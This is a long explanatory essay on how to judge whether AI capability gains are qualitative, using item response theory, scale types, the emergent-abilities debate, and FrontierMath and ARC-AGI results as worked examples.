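# Measuring how deep AI capability gains are: benchmarks, task evidence, surveys and demonstrations

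## Four meanings of a qualitative gain, and the terms used to measure one

AI developers release new models every few weeks, and almost every one beats its predecessor on some test. It is harder to tell from the higher score whether the new model does more of what the old one did or can do something of a different kind, which people usually call a qualitative gain.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, described "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The same day Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose general index of ability gave Astra the same score as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

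Both verdicts can be true, because ARC Prize looked at one unusual test and Artificial Analysis looked at an average over many tests. Someone who calls a gain qualitative may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

### The four claims

A *trend break* is a gain larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number per model, and the best number has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, scored 161.7, so the trend predicts a score of about 169 six months later. A model that scored 176 then would be six months ahead of the trend, which would be decent evidence of a break, while a score of 170 would be evidence against one. The index can't reliably detect small leads, because the 90% interval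 for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, which is about five months of progress at the current rate. The result also depends heavily on which earlier trend is extrapolated. Models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning gained only 6 points a year, and compared with that trend, nearly every leading model of the past two years looks like a break.

A *shape change* is a gain on hard tasks beyond what a model's general level predicts. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), so a model's general level gives a fair prediction of how it will do on hard tasks. Similarly, a pupil who gets better at arithmetic over a year can be expected to solve a few more long proof questions too. If she suddenly started getting the proofs right while her arithmetic stayed the same, that would resemble a shape change.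 The evidence for one in an AI system would be a larger gain on hard questions than the gain on easier ones implies, appearing on several tests. Without that surplus, even a high score on the hard questions does not show a shape change.

A *threshold crossing* means completing a whole kind of task that earlier systems never completed, such as moving a company's software to a new database from start to finish when earlier systems managed only parts of the job. A few verified completions are strong evidence of a crossing, but the claim fails if an older system can do the same task with better tools or more attempts. Average scores are poor evidence either way. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of April 2026 on the puzzle games that Astra later mostly solved. These scores don't establish that Astra crossed a threshold,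 because the scoring also rewards solving a game in few moves, and a model that finished some games could still score near zero. The comparison would also have to include every model that came out in between.

*Novelty* covers success on problems unlike the training material, and also success through ideas that experts judge new. A system might achieve the first without the second by solving an unfamiliar puzzle with an ordinary method. Epoch AI has tested models on puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and scores have risen even though developers seem unlikely to have trained on that game. Evidence against a gain in novelty would include failures like one that ARC Prize found, in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 mistook unfamiliar games for other games. Human experts have to judge whether an idea is new. In August 2026, Epoch AI summarized mathematicians' view of AI insights so far as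 the sort that people regularly come up with themselves.

A system can meet one of these descriptions without the others. If a developer spends far more on training and its next model reaches next year's expected scores on every familiar test, easy and hard alike, that is only a trend break. A model exactly on trend may be the first to finish some week-long task, simply because it was the next model released. A mediocre model might find one new proof by chance while its average score hardly changes. If a developer gives up some performance on easy tasks to improve on hard ones, the shape of the model's capabilities changes without a trend break.

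In practice, people make several of these claims at once. In December 2024, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, called OpenAI's o3 model a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued partly from speed, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-1, the original test in the series, had taken four years to climb from 0% to 5%, and o3 reached 75.7%. He also said that o3 adapted to novel tasks as no earlier GPT model had. These are separate claims, one of a trend break and one of novelty, and each needs its own check. The evidence for novelty is less clear because OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. To measure the trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the leading models since September 2024, including the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore compatible with steady progress on the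 average of many tests, although this line was already steeper than the earlier one.

### Terms for tests and their faults

Most of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. It can matter as much as the model does. ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with a plain harness, which lets the model carry forward its own notes, and at 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. A *reasoning model* is trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

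*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers it should work out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the ARC-AGI competition, argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge, and counts this as a new form of contamination. The usual defence is to keep test questions secret. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over a few versions in 2026.

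The same revisions removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because of *saturation*, meaning the best scores were so near the top of the scale that the test no longer distinguished between strong systems.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what people say it measures. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that a high score "can establish strong performance on that benchmark" but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. Developers can widen the gap between what a test measures and what people say it measures through "benchmaxxing". Epoch AI uses the word for developers who push up benchmark scores while the underlying abilities lag. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered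 the AGI era*, two Stanford researchers use it more narrowly, for rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power until a peak score appears.

### One gain, several sizes

Even a clean test with a sensible harness can make the same improvement look huge or trivial. The simplest way to see why is the *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests. It belongs to *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In the Rasch model, success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

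P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. The unit on both scales is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task.

Now let a system gain exactly one logit, and give it three tasks.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Gain in percentage points |
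|---|---|---|---|
| Three logits harder than the system's starting ability | 5% | 12% | 7 |
| Matching the system's starting ability | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Three logits easier than the system's starting ability | 95% | 98% | 3 |

The system has improved by the same amount in every row. A tester with the middling task would report a big advance, and a tester with the easy one would report next to nothing. Someone who prefers ratios could truthfully say that success on the hard task more than doubled, or that failures on the easy task fell by more than half. (Whether the logit deserves to be the unit at all is a separate dispute.)

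The small gains at the edges are *floor and ceiling effects*. Every system scores near zero on a test that is much too hard and near 100% on one that is much too easy, so the scores hide real differences. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a 95% score by about two questions either way, so a rise from 95% to 98% is hard to tell from luck. Translating scores into logits doesn't solve the problem. Under its more generous harness, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. Taken literally, the formula would make the lower setting 2.7 logits better.

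Tests also differ in how sharply they respond to ability. IRT handles this with a second number for each question or benchmark, its *discrimination*, which acts as a slope in the same formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A slope of 1 gives the Rasch model. If a system's ability rises from one logit below a task's difficulty to one logit above it, its success rate rises from 27% to 73% with a slope of 1, and from 5% to 95% with a slope of 3. Anyone who saw only the results with the steeper slope would think the system had suddenly gained a new ability. They might be right in the sense that it had crossed a threshold, but they would have no grounds for claiming a trend break.

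The formula also helps identify shape changes, because it gives a prediction to compare results against. If a system goes from 50% to 73% on middling tasks, the Rasch model expects it to go from 5% to 12% on tasks three logits harder. Reaching 12% would therefore not be a shape change, but reaching 30% would be a gain of more than two logits where the model predicted one, and would need explaining.

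OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work with tools, complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are nearly identical in percentage points, but in logits they are about 1.0 and 1.3. The longer tasks therefore improved slightly more, which is the direction a shape change would take. This evidence is weak because the rates are estimates and the tasks vary enormously in difficulty. In OpenAI's breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

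The choice of tests also explains how Astra's tie with GPT-5.6 Sol had become a six-point lead by 9 September, after Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index. Weeks later Live Science still described the score as "completely flat". Astra had not changed, but the firm had dropped the saturated science questions and added, among other things, newer tests of command-line software work and business workflows. Astra beat its predecessor on both. We can't tell from the six-point lead alone whether the old index hid a real gain behind a ceiling or the new one happens to favour what Astra does well.

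### Which evidence can test which claim

Researchers use several kinds of evidence, and each suits some of the four claims better than others. A combined index is probably the best tool for detecting trend breaks but a bad one for detecting shape changes, because averaging removes the pattern of results across questions. Detecting shape changes requires item-level data, meaning each system's result on each question. A single successful demonstration can show that something is possible, but the audience rarely learns how many attempts failed.

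| Kind of evidence | Claims it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single benchmarks | Threshold crossing; novelty, if the tasks are secret and unlike the training material | Floor and ceiling effects, harness, contamination |
| Combined indices | Trend break | The result depends on which tests go in |
| Task length in human working time | Trend break; threshold crossing | Needs many long tasks with reliable human times |
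| Item-level data | Shape change | Needs many systems' results on the same questions |
| Trials and records of real work | Threshold crossing; trend break within one workplace | The work changes along with the systems |
| Surveys | Trend break, weakly | People report impressions, and their expectations shift |
| Public demonstrations and claimed discoveries | Threshold crossing; novelty, if independent experts examine the result | Selection of successes |

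## Why AI scores have no natural unit of progress

A trend break is a gain that beats the earlier rate of progress, so claiming one means comparing the sizes of gains, such as this year's and last year's. That comparison only makes sense on an *interval scale*, where one unit is the same amount everywhere. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 70 to 80. An *ordinal scale* gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race, where second place could be a metre or a whole lap behind the winner. As measures of capability, AI test scores are mostly ordinal, even though they are reported as percentages or points. We can usually tell which of two models is better, but not by how much.

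Suppose the best model scores 20% on a test in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. Measured in percentage points, progress is steady. But perhaps each extra point is harder to gain than the last, and real ability grows with the square of the score. The second gain is then two-thirds larger than the first, and the third model is eight months ahead of a straight-line trend through the first two. If ability instead grows by one unit each time the score doubles, the third model is about five months behind that trend. All three interpretations rank the models in the same order and fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell which is right from the scores alone.

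### Two steps from a score to what people care about

Two steps separate a score from what people want to know. The first goes from the score to what it measures, for instance from 60 correct answers to a general skill at answering that sort of question. The second goes from that skill to what people care about, such as being a good mathematician.

If a careful count shows that one court interpreter knows 40,000 words of a language and another knows 20,000, the first has twice the vocabulary. The count is a much looser guide to their skill. The first interpreter is probably better, but it would be strange to call her twice as good, or to say that going from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves an interpreter as much as going from 39,000 to 40,000.

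A model with a higher score is probably better if a higher score usually goes with more of the skill, and more of the skill usually goes with more of what we care about. This can still fail when two models are close, or when one solves more of the easy questions and the other more of the hard ones. Scores are a much less reliable guide to the size of an improvement, because that requires both relationships to be close to proportional. If either is not, equal gains in score can correspond to unequal gains in what we care about, even when the ranking is correct.

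The second step can also differ between uses, so the same ten-point gain on a test could add almost no value in one use and nearly all of it in another. A system that calculates drug doses is useless at 90% accuracy and still dangerous at 99%, so nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that searches for proofs could be valuable with a 1% success rate, because a mathematician can check its output and discard the failures.

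Other fields have had the same problem. The psychologist Joel Michell has long complained that his colleagues treat mental traits as quantities without first testing whether they are. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, but physicists eventually settled on a real temperature scale by developing a theory of heat alongside better instruments. Researchers don't yet have a comparable theory of AI capability.

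### Exams and chess ratings

School exams are the closest human counterpart to benchmarks. A pupil who scores 60% has 50% more correct answers than one who scores 40%, but few teachers would call her 50% better at maths. Schools mostly use marks to rank pupils or decide who passes, and for that the marks only need to put pupils in the right order. AI commentators tend to use the same kind of number to judge how much a model has improved. If a model gains 20 percentage points on a maths test of 300 questions, it has solved 60 more of them, but someone would have to look at those questions to find out whether it has become better at mathematics generally or picked up one trick that they share.

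Ratings from head-to-head contests look more promising. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, every player has a strength, and the strengths determine who is likely to win:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The model gives a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero as well as equal units. A player with strength zero always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent. Chess Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A lead of 100 points therefore means the same odds at any level, but a player rated 2,800 is not twice as strong as one rated 1,400.

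This is also mathematically equivalent to the Rasch model, with a question in place of the opponent and a correct answer counted as a win. Any benchmark can therefore have an Elo-style scale, on which one logit is worth about 174 points. On questions of equal difficulty, a pupil who scores 60% has odds of 3 to 2 of answering correctly, and a pupil who scores 40% has odds of 2 to 3. The first pupil is 2.25 times as strong in terms of these odds but, like the 50% figure, this ratio doesn't measure how much better she is at maths.

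Chess ratings avoid most of this trouble because being good at chess is nearly the same as being likely to win. But the best chess programs now almost never lose to humans, so their odds of winning are too large to estimate, and it seems wrong to call them infinitely better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from never blundering. When they play each other from the normal starting position, they draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions, and it's debatable whether this tests the same skill. Odds also depend on how much luck a game involves. The better side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, so equal gaps in skill can produce very different odds.

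Most work has no opponent. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but this does not show that it is a thousand times better at building software.

Statistical modelling can't give AI scores a natural unit. The Rasch model gives equal units only if all the questions have the same discrimination, meaning that an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on each. Choosing questions that meet this condition would produce a proper interval scale, but only for the odds of answering those questions correctly. Mokken scaling drops the assumption about the shape of the curve relating ability to success, but it gives only an order. Similar objections apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose spacing depends on an assumed curve, and to time horizons, which count human working time.

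### Measures with natural units

Some measures seem to have natural units, which mean something outside the test and don't need to be converted into points. Examples include the money an AI agent earns, the hours it saves a worker, and how often judges prefer its report to a professional's in blind comparisons.

These measures handle the first step. If the question is how much money a system can make running a particular shop, the bank balance measures that directly, and one system's profit can meaningfully be twice another's. The second step becomes a problem again when someone treats the money as a measure of ability. A trading system that is only slightly faster than another might take every profitable trade and leave the other with nothing. Profits also depend on prices and competitors, which can change while the system stays the same.

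Hours saved depend on the worker, since a system that halves the time a beginner needs might only hinder an expert. Win rates against professionals can't exceed 100%, and they don't measure the margin, so a slightly better report and a vastly better one each count as one win.

So natural units avoid the objection only when the claim is about the unit itself. I think that is still a good reason to prefer them, because people can check a claim like "the system earned twice as much in the same shop" and may care about it directly, unlike the claim that "the system is twice as capable."

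### The dispute over emergent abilities

A well-known argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly centred on the choice of scoring scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases where small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

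One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed without the redesign they had suggested.

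The critical size for an ability varies between models. Wei and colleagues also listed 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They thought better training data might be one reason.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then its score is roughly p multiplied by itself L times:

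P(whole answer correct) ≈ p^L

The same arithmetic applies to any task that fails if one step fails. Here is a task with 20 steps:

| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The model's average number of correct steps rises only from 16 to nearly 20, but it goes from almost never finishing the whole task to finishing it fairly reliably. The improvement from 95% to 99% is the smallest of the three per step, at four percentage points, but the largest on the whole task, at 46 points.

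Switching to logits doesn't resolve the disagreement. The largest gain is from 95% to 99% when measured in logits per step, but from 80% to 90% when measured in logits on the whole task. Nothing in the table determines which improvement was really the biggest.

(The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better than the table suggests.)

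"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Four GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance jumped with model size. Scoring the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct each answer showed smooth improvement instead. Generating more test questions also showed that the small models got some answers exactly right, which the original tests had been too short to detect.

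*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the reported jumps in ability. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but said that scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only picks an answer from a list. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing. If a model's probability for the right answer out of two rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, which squares the distance between that probability and 100%, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier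 score, the jumps they examined disappeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by counting a model as correct only if it classified several images in a row without a mistake. BIG-Bench also offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, so some will look like jumps by chance.

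This is strong evidence that the scoring produced many of the sudden jumps, but it doesn't show that the smooth measure is the right one. A bookkeeper has little use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, and a database migration that fails partway through may be worse than one that never started. People who need whole tasks done should measure success on whole tasks, which can rise very quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. They also say that language models may have other abilities that really are emergent. When Quanta Magazine covered the work in 2024, other scientists said it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

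### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the choice of metric as the first thing to check when an ability seems to emerge suddenly. If a model passes a test only when an underlying continuous score exceeds a cutoff, a gradual rise in that score can look like a jump. The suggested checks include using a continuous score, varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. A claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under these checks.

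Some claims still hold when the metric changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. On certain tasks, ability appeared only once the loss fell below a particular value, and this threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

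The most informative experiments are in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell how much of a result is luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others hadn't, and few scored in between.

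The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score based on the model's worst error on any single token, so the scoring alone did not create the gap between success and failure. But the probability of success rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump because one run landed in the lower cluster and the next in the upper one. Training the same sizes with a different seed could give a smooth line.

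One change in the probabilities themselves was abrupt. Single-layer models never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at a certain minimum size. Performance in a typical run jumped only at a larger size, where most runs succeeded.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, scrambled the top layer and trained them further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored almost nothing because they didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, they split into a failing group and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them roughly reached or exceeded the guessing level. The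 split at 10% also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. Much of this jump came from learning to produce a valid answer, a rather modest ability. We also can't tell from this experiment how often large models trained from scratch behave this way, and repeating their training dozens of times to find out would cost far too much.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports another kind of jump, during the training of a single small model. Several continuous measures of the model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. An arbitrary pass mark can't explain that, but these changes are very different from a jump in a useful skill.

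*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. It also questions whether a steep curve is the right evidence of emergence. Following an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, it calls for researchers to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, then interfere with that mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have begun to do this for a handful of abilities, but not for most of the 137 that Wei catalogued. In late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

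### Stating a theory of capability

One response is to ask evaluators to state what their scores are meant to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators never state theirs. Someone who reports average accuracy is using classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and all questions count equally. Under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they answer different questions correctly. A third approach lists separate skills and estimates which ones the model has mastered.

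Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven open models on eight language tasks, with several phrasings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differed. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm-detection test, yet its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm test because those questions were easier. When Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" to the list of skills in the skill-based theory, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly, because some of their mistakes could now be attributed to a lack of knowledge. This is a small demonstration with small models, but it is what we would expect if the order of models is robust and the size of the differences between them depends on assumptions.

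They propose an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured and which sources of variation they have ignored. Evaluators should also rerun the analysis under other plausible theories where they can. This rerun is probably the most useful item for claims about big leaps, since a leap that appears under only one theory deserves little weight.

Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks can serve as quick tools for engineers or as predictors of results in real use. But they point out that people go on to quote the same scores as evidence of scientific progress, and then the hidden assumptions matter. Stating a theory doesn't create a natural unit, but readers can at least see which unit is being used.

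### What the objection does to the four claims

The lack of a natural unit most affects claims about trend breaks. "Capability has sped up" has no definite meaning without an interval scale of capability, so the claim must be narrowed to "scores on this measure have sped up".

Stating a gain in months only partly removes the dependence on the choice of scale. If one developer reaches in June the score that the leader reached in January, it is five months behind on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. But calculating how many months a model is ahead of the trend requires extrapolating to scores that nobody had reached, and the result depends on the scale because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

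We can check whether a break still appears under reasonable changes of scale. In the example of 20%, 40% and 60%, it doesn't. If the third model had scored 95%, it would have been ahead of trend on all three readings, but its lead would range from three months to about five years. We could then be fairly confident that there was a break, but we should ignore most claims about its size.

Some apparent shape changes depend on the choice of scale. OpenAI's agents gained slightly more on the longer research tasks when measured in logits, but a slightly different curve could erase that difference. A reversal, where a new model does worse than an old one on easy tasks but better on hard ones, would be solid evidence of a shape change if the tests had enough questions to rule out chance. Stretching or squeezing either scale can't undo a reversal, because it doesn't change which model scores higher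 on each test.

Threshold crossings are still meaningful without a natural unit, because they only require knowing whether a system completed the task. But someone has to decide how reliably the system must complete it. In the 20-step example, a model with 80% success per step finishes the job about once in a hundred attempts, so on a generous definition it has already crossed the threshold, even though the model with 99% success per step finishes about 82 times in a hundred.

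The objection that AI scores have no natural unit hardly applies to novelty. It can be hard to tell whether a problem resembles the training material, or whether a proof contains an idea new to mathematicians, but the difficulty has nothing to do with units.

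## Results on single benchmarks

In July 2025 the best AI model could answer about one in sixteen of a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 the best model answered nearly all of a corrected version of the set. Something clearly improved a great deal, even if the scores aren't on an interval scale. It's harder to say which of the four claims a rise like this supports, and the answer often depends on details such as how many questions were faulty and what software ran the model.

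### FrontierMath Tier 4

The problems come from FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run short Python programs while it works, then submits a final answer of a stated type, such as a number. Only that answer counts, so a model can get full credit for a correct value without being able to prove it, though a mathematician would consider the work incomplete without a proof.

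Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that OpenAI's o4-mini led Tier 4 in July 2025 with 6.3% (three of the 48 non-public problems), while most leading models scored 0%. Other accounts give o4-mini about 5%, a difference of less than one problem, since each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two later runs of GPT-5 Pro, each of which solved six problems (13%). GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems across the two runs, so a second attempt raised its score to 17% with no change in the model.

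OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI holds back (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). The sample is too small to rule out some benefit from access, but there is no sign of one.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, comes from a different set of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems. It corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 43. Two of those are public, and solving 40 of the other 41 gives a score of 97.6%.

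So the two scores aren't strictly comparable. On the old set, a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored only about 62%. Some faults were milder. For instance, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader in January 2026, re-marked the old answers to one problem and credited five versions of OpenAI's models with solving it.

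The faults can't explain most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all 12 corrected problems in addition to its original three, it would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37%, which is 61 points below Astra. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

This is better evidence that models crossed a threshold than that they broke from a trend. Most models scored zero on Tier 4 in mid-2025, so there was hardly any earlier rate of progress to compare with Astra's result. Steady growth in ability can also produce a steep rise in scores once models start solving some of the problems on a hard test. Models do now reliably find answers that they nearly always missed before. The people who wrote the problems already knew those answers, and Epoch AI keeps a separate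 list of open problems to test whether models can find answers that nobody knows yet.

### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

FrontierMath requires knowledge that takes people years to acquire, while the ARC-AGI tests are designed to make such knowledge useless. In 2019 François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it this morning and the other has played for ten years, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. ARC Prize similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

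Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives a few pairs of coloured grids that show a pattern before and after some change. The test-taker must work out the rule, for instance that every enclosed shape fills with colour, and apply it to a new grid. Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two people solved each task that ARC Prize kept. The usual statement that humans score 100% therefore describes a group's combined results, and a typical person working alone could score much lower.

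The best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A system that refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% by July 2026, and its GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to a post on the forum Elektrine that quotes the test's technical report, ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. ARC Prize also counted the actions people needed on each level, and a model loses marks if it needs more than the median person who completed the level.

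Every leading model scored under 1% when the benchmark launched, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The table tracks the best scores with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for all developers. The last column treats these scores as success rates, which is only approximately right because they also include marks for efficiency.

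| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

Each gain was larger than the one before in percentage points, with Astra's the largest, but the order is reversed in logits. Whether Astra broke the trend on this test therefore depends on the choice of scale, although six months is a short time to go from the floor to well over half on any scale.

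### Why ARC Prize saw a step change but not AGI

ARC Prize based its verdict on how Astra played as well as on its score. In the spring, models often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, which recorded where objects were and which actions had to happen in what order. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but with less precision. When a different harness let Astra run code, it built small programs for each game. In a maze with guards it started with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. (The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't compare those runs with theirs.)

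With the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep wasting moves even after they could finish the games. This pattern is a reason to expect jumps in scores, because a slightly better chance of figuring out a game can move a model's score on it from almost nothing to almost full marks.

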